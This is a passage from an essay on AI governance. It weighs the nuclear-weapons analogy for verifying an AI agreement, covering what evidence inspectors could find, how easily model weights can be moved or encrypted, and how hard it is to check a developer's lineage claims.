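In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) say that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is "distorting the conversation about regulation." Hatz disagrees, arguing that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts for analysing rivalry between states and cautionary examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

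Her defence works well for policy. For example, the failures of early safeguards are a good reason not to design an AI agreement that checks only declared data centres. Her defence is less help to a forensic examiner, who needs a specific trace to measure and interpret. For the examiner, the comparison depends on whether a developer who breaks the rules leaves such a trace where the examiner can find it.

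### Who controls the evidence?

A state can keep inspectors out of a building, as Syria did for years, but once it lets them in, it has little control over what they find in the dust. Iran had months to alter the workshop at Kalaye Electric, and inspectors still found enriched uranium there.

Swabbing the walls of a data centre would reveal nothing about the models inside. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single small drive. Its owner could send it abroad in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries ten billion bits a second, then erase the original. If the owner encrypted the file instead, inspectors who seized the drive would be unable to read it.

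AI developers leave some evidence that they cannot easily suppress. Data centres use electricity and give off heat, chip purchases leave records, and employees may talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 alone. Such evidence may show that someone ran many chips for months, but apart from what employees say, it reveals little about which data or earlier model was used to make the new one.

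A model's outputs can reveal more, and some lineage tests need only those outputs. But a state that has trained a forbidden model can keep it for its own use. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors who examined only public products would miss secret uses such as cyberattacks.

Examiners can study weights only if someone releases, leaks or hands them over, so an agreement would have to require developers to submit them and treat refusal as a violation in itself. Even then, the developer would choose which file to submit, whereas nobody in Iran chose which particles inspectors would find at Natanz.
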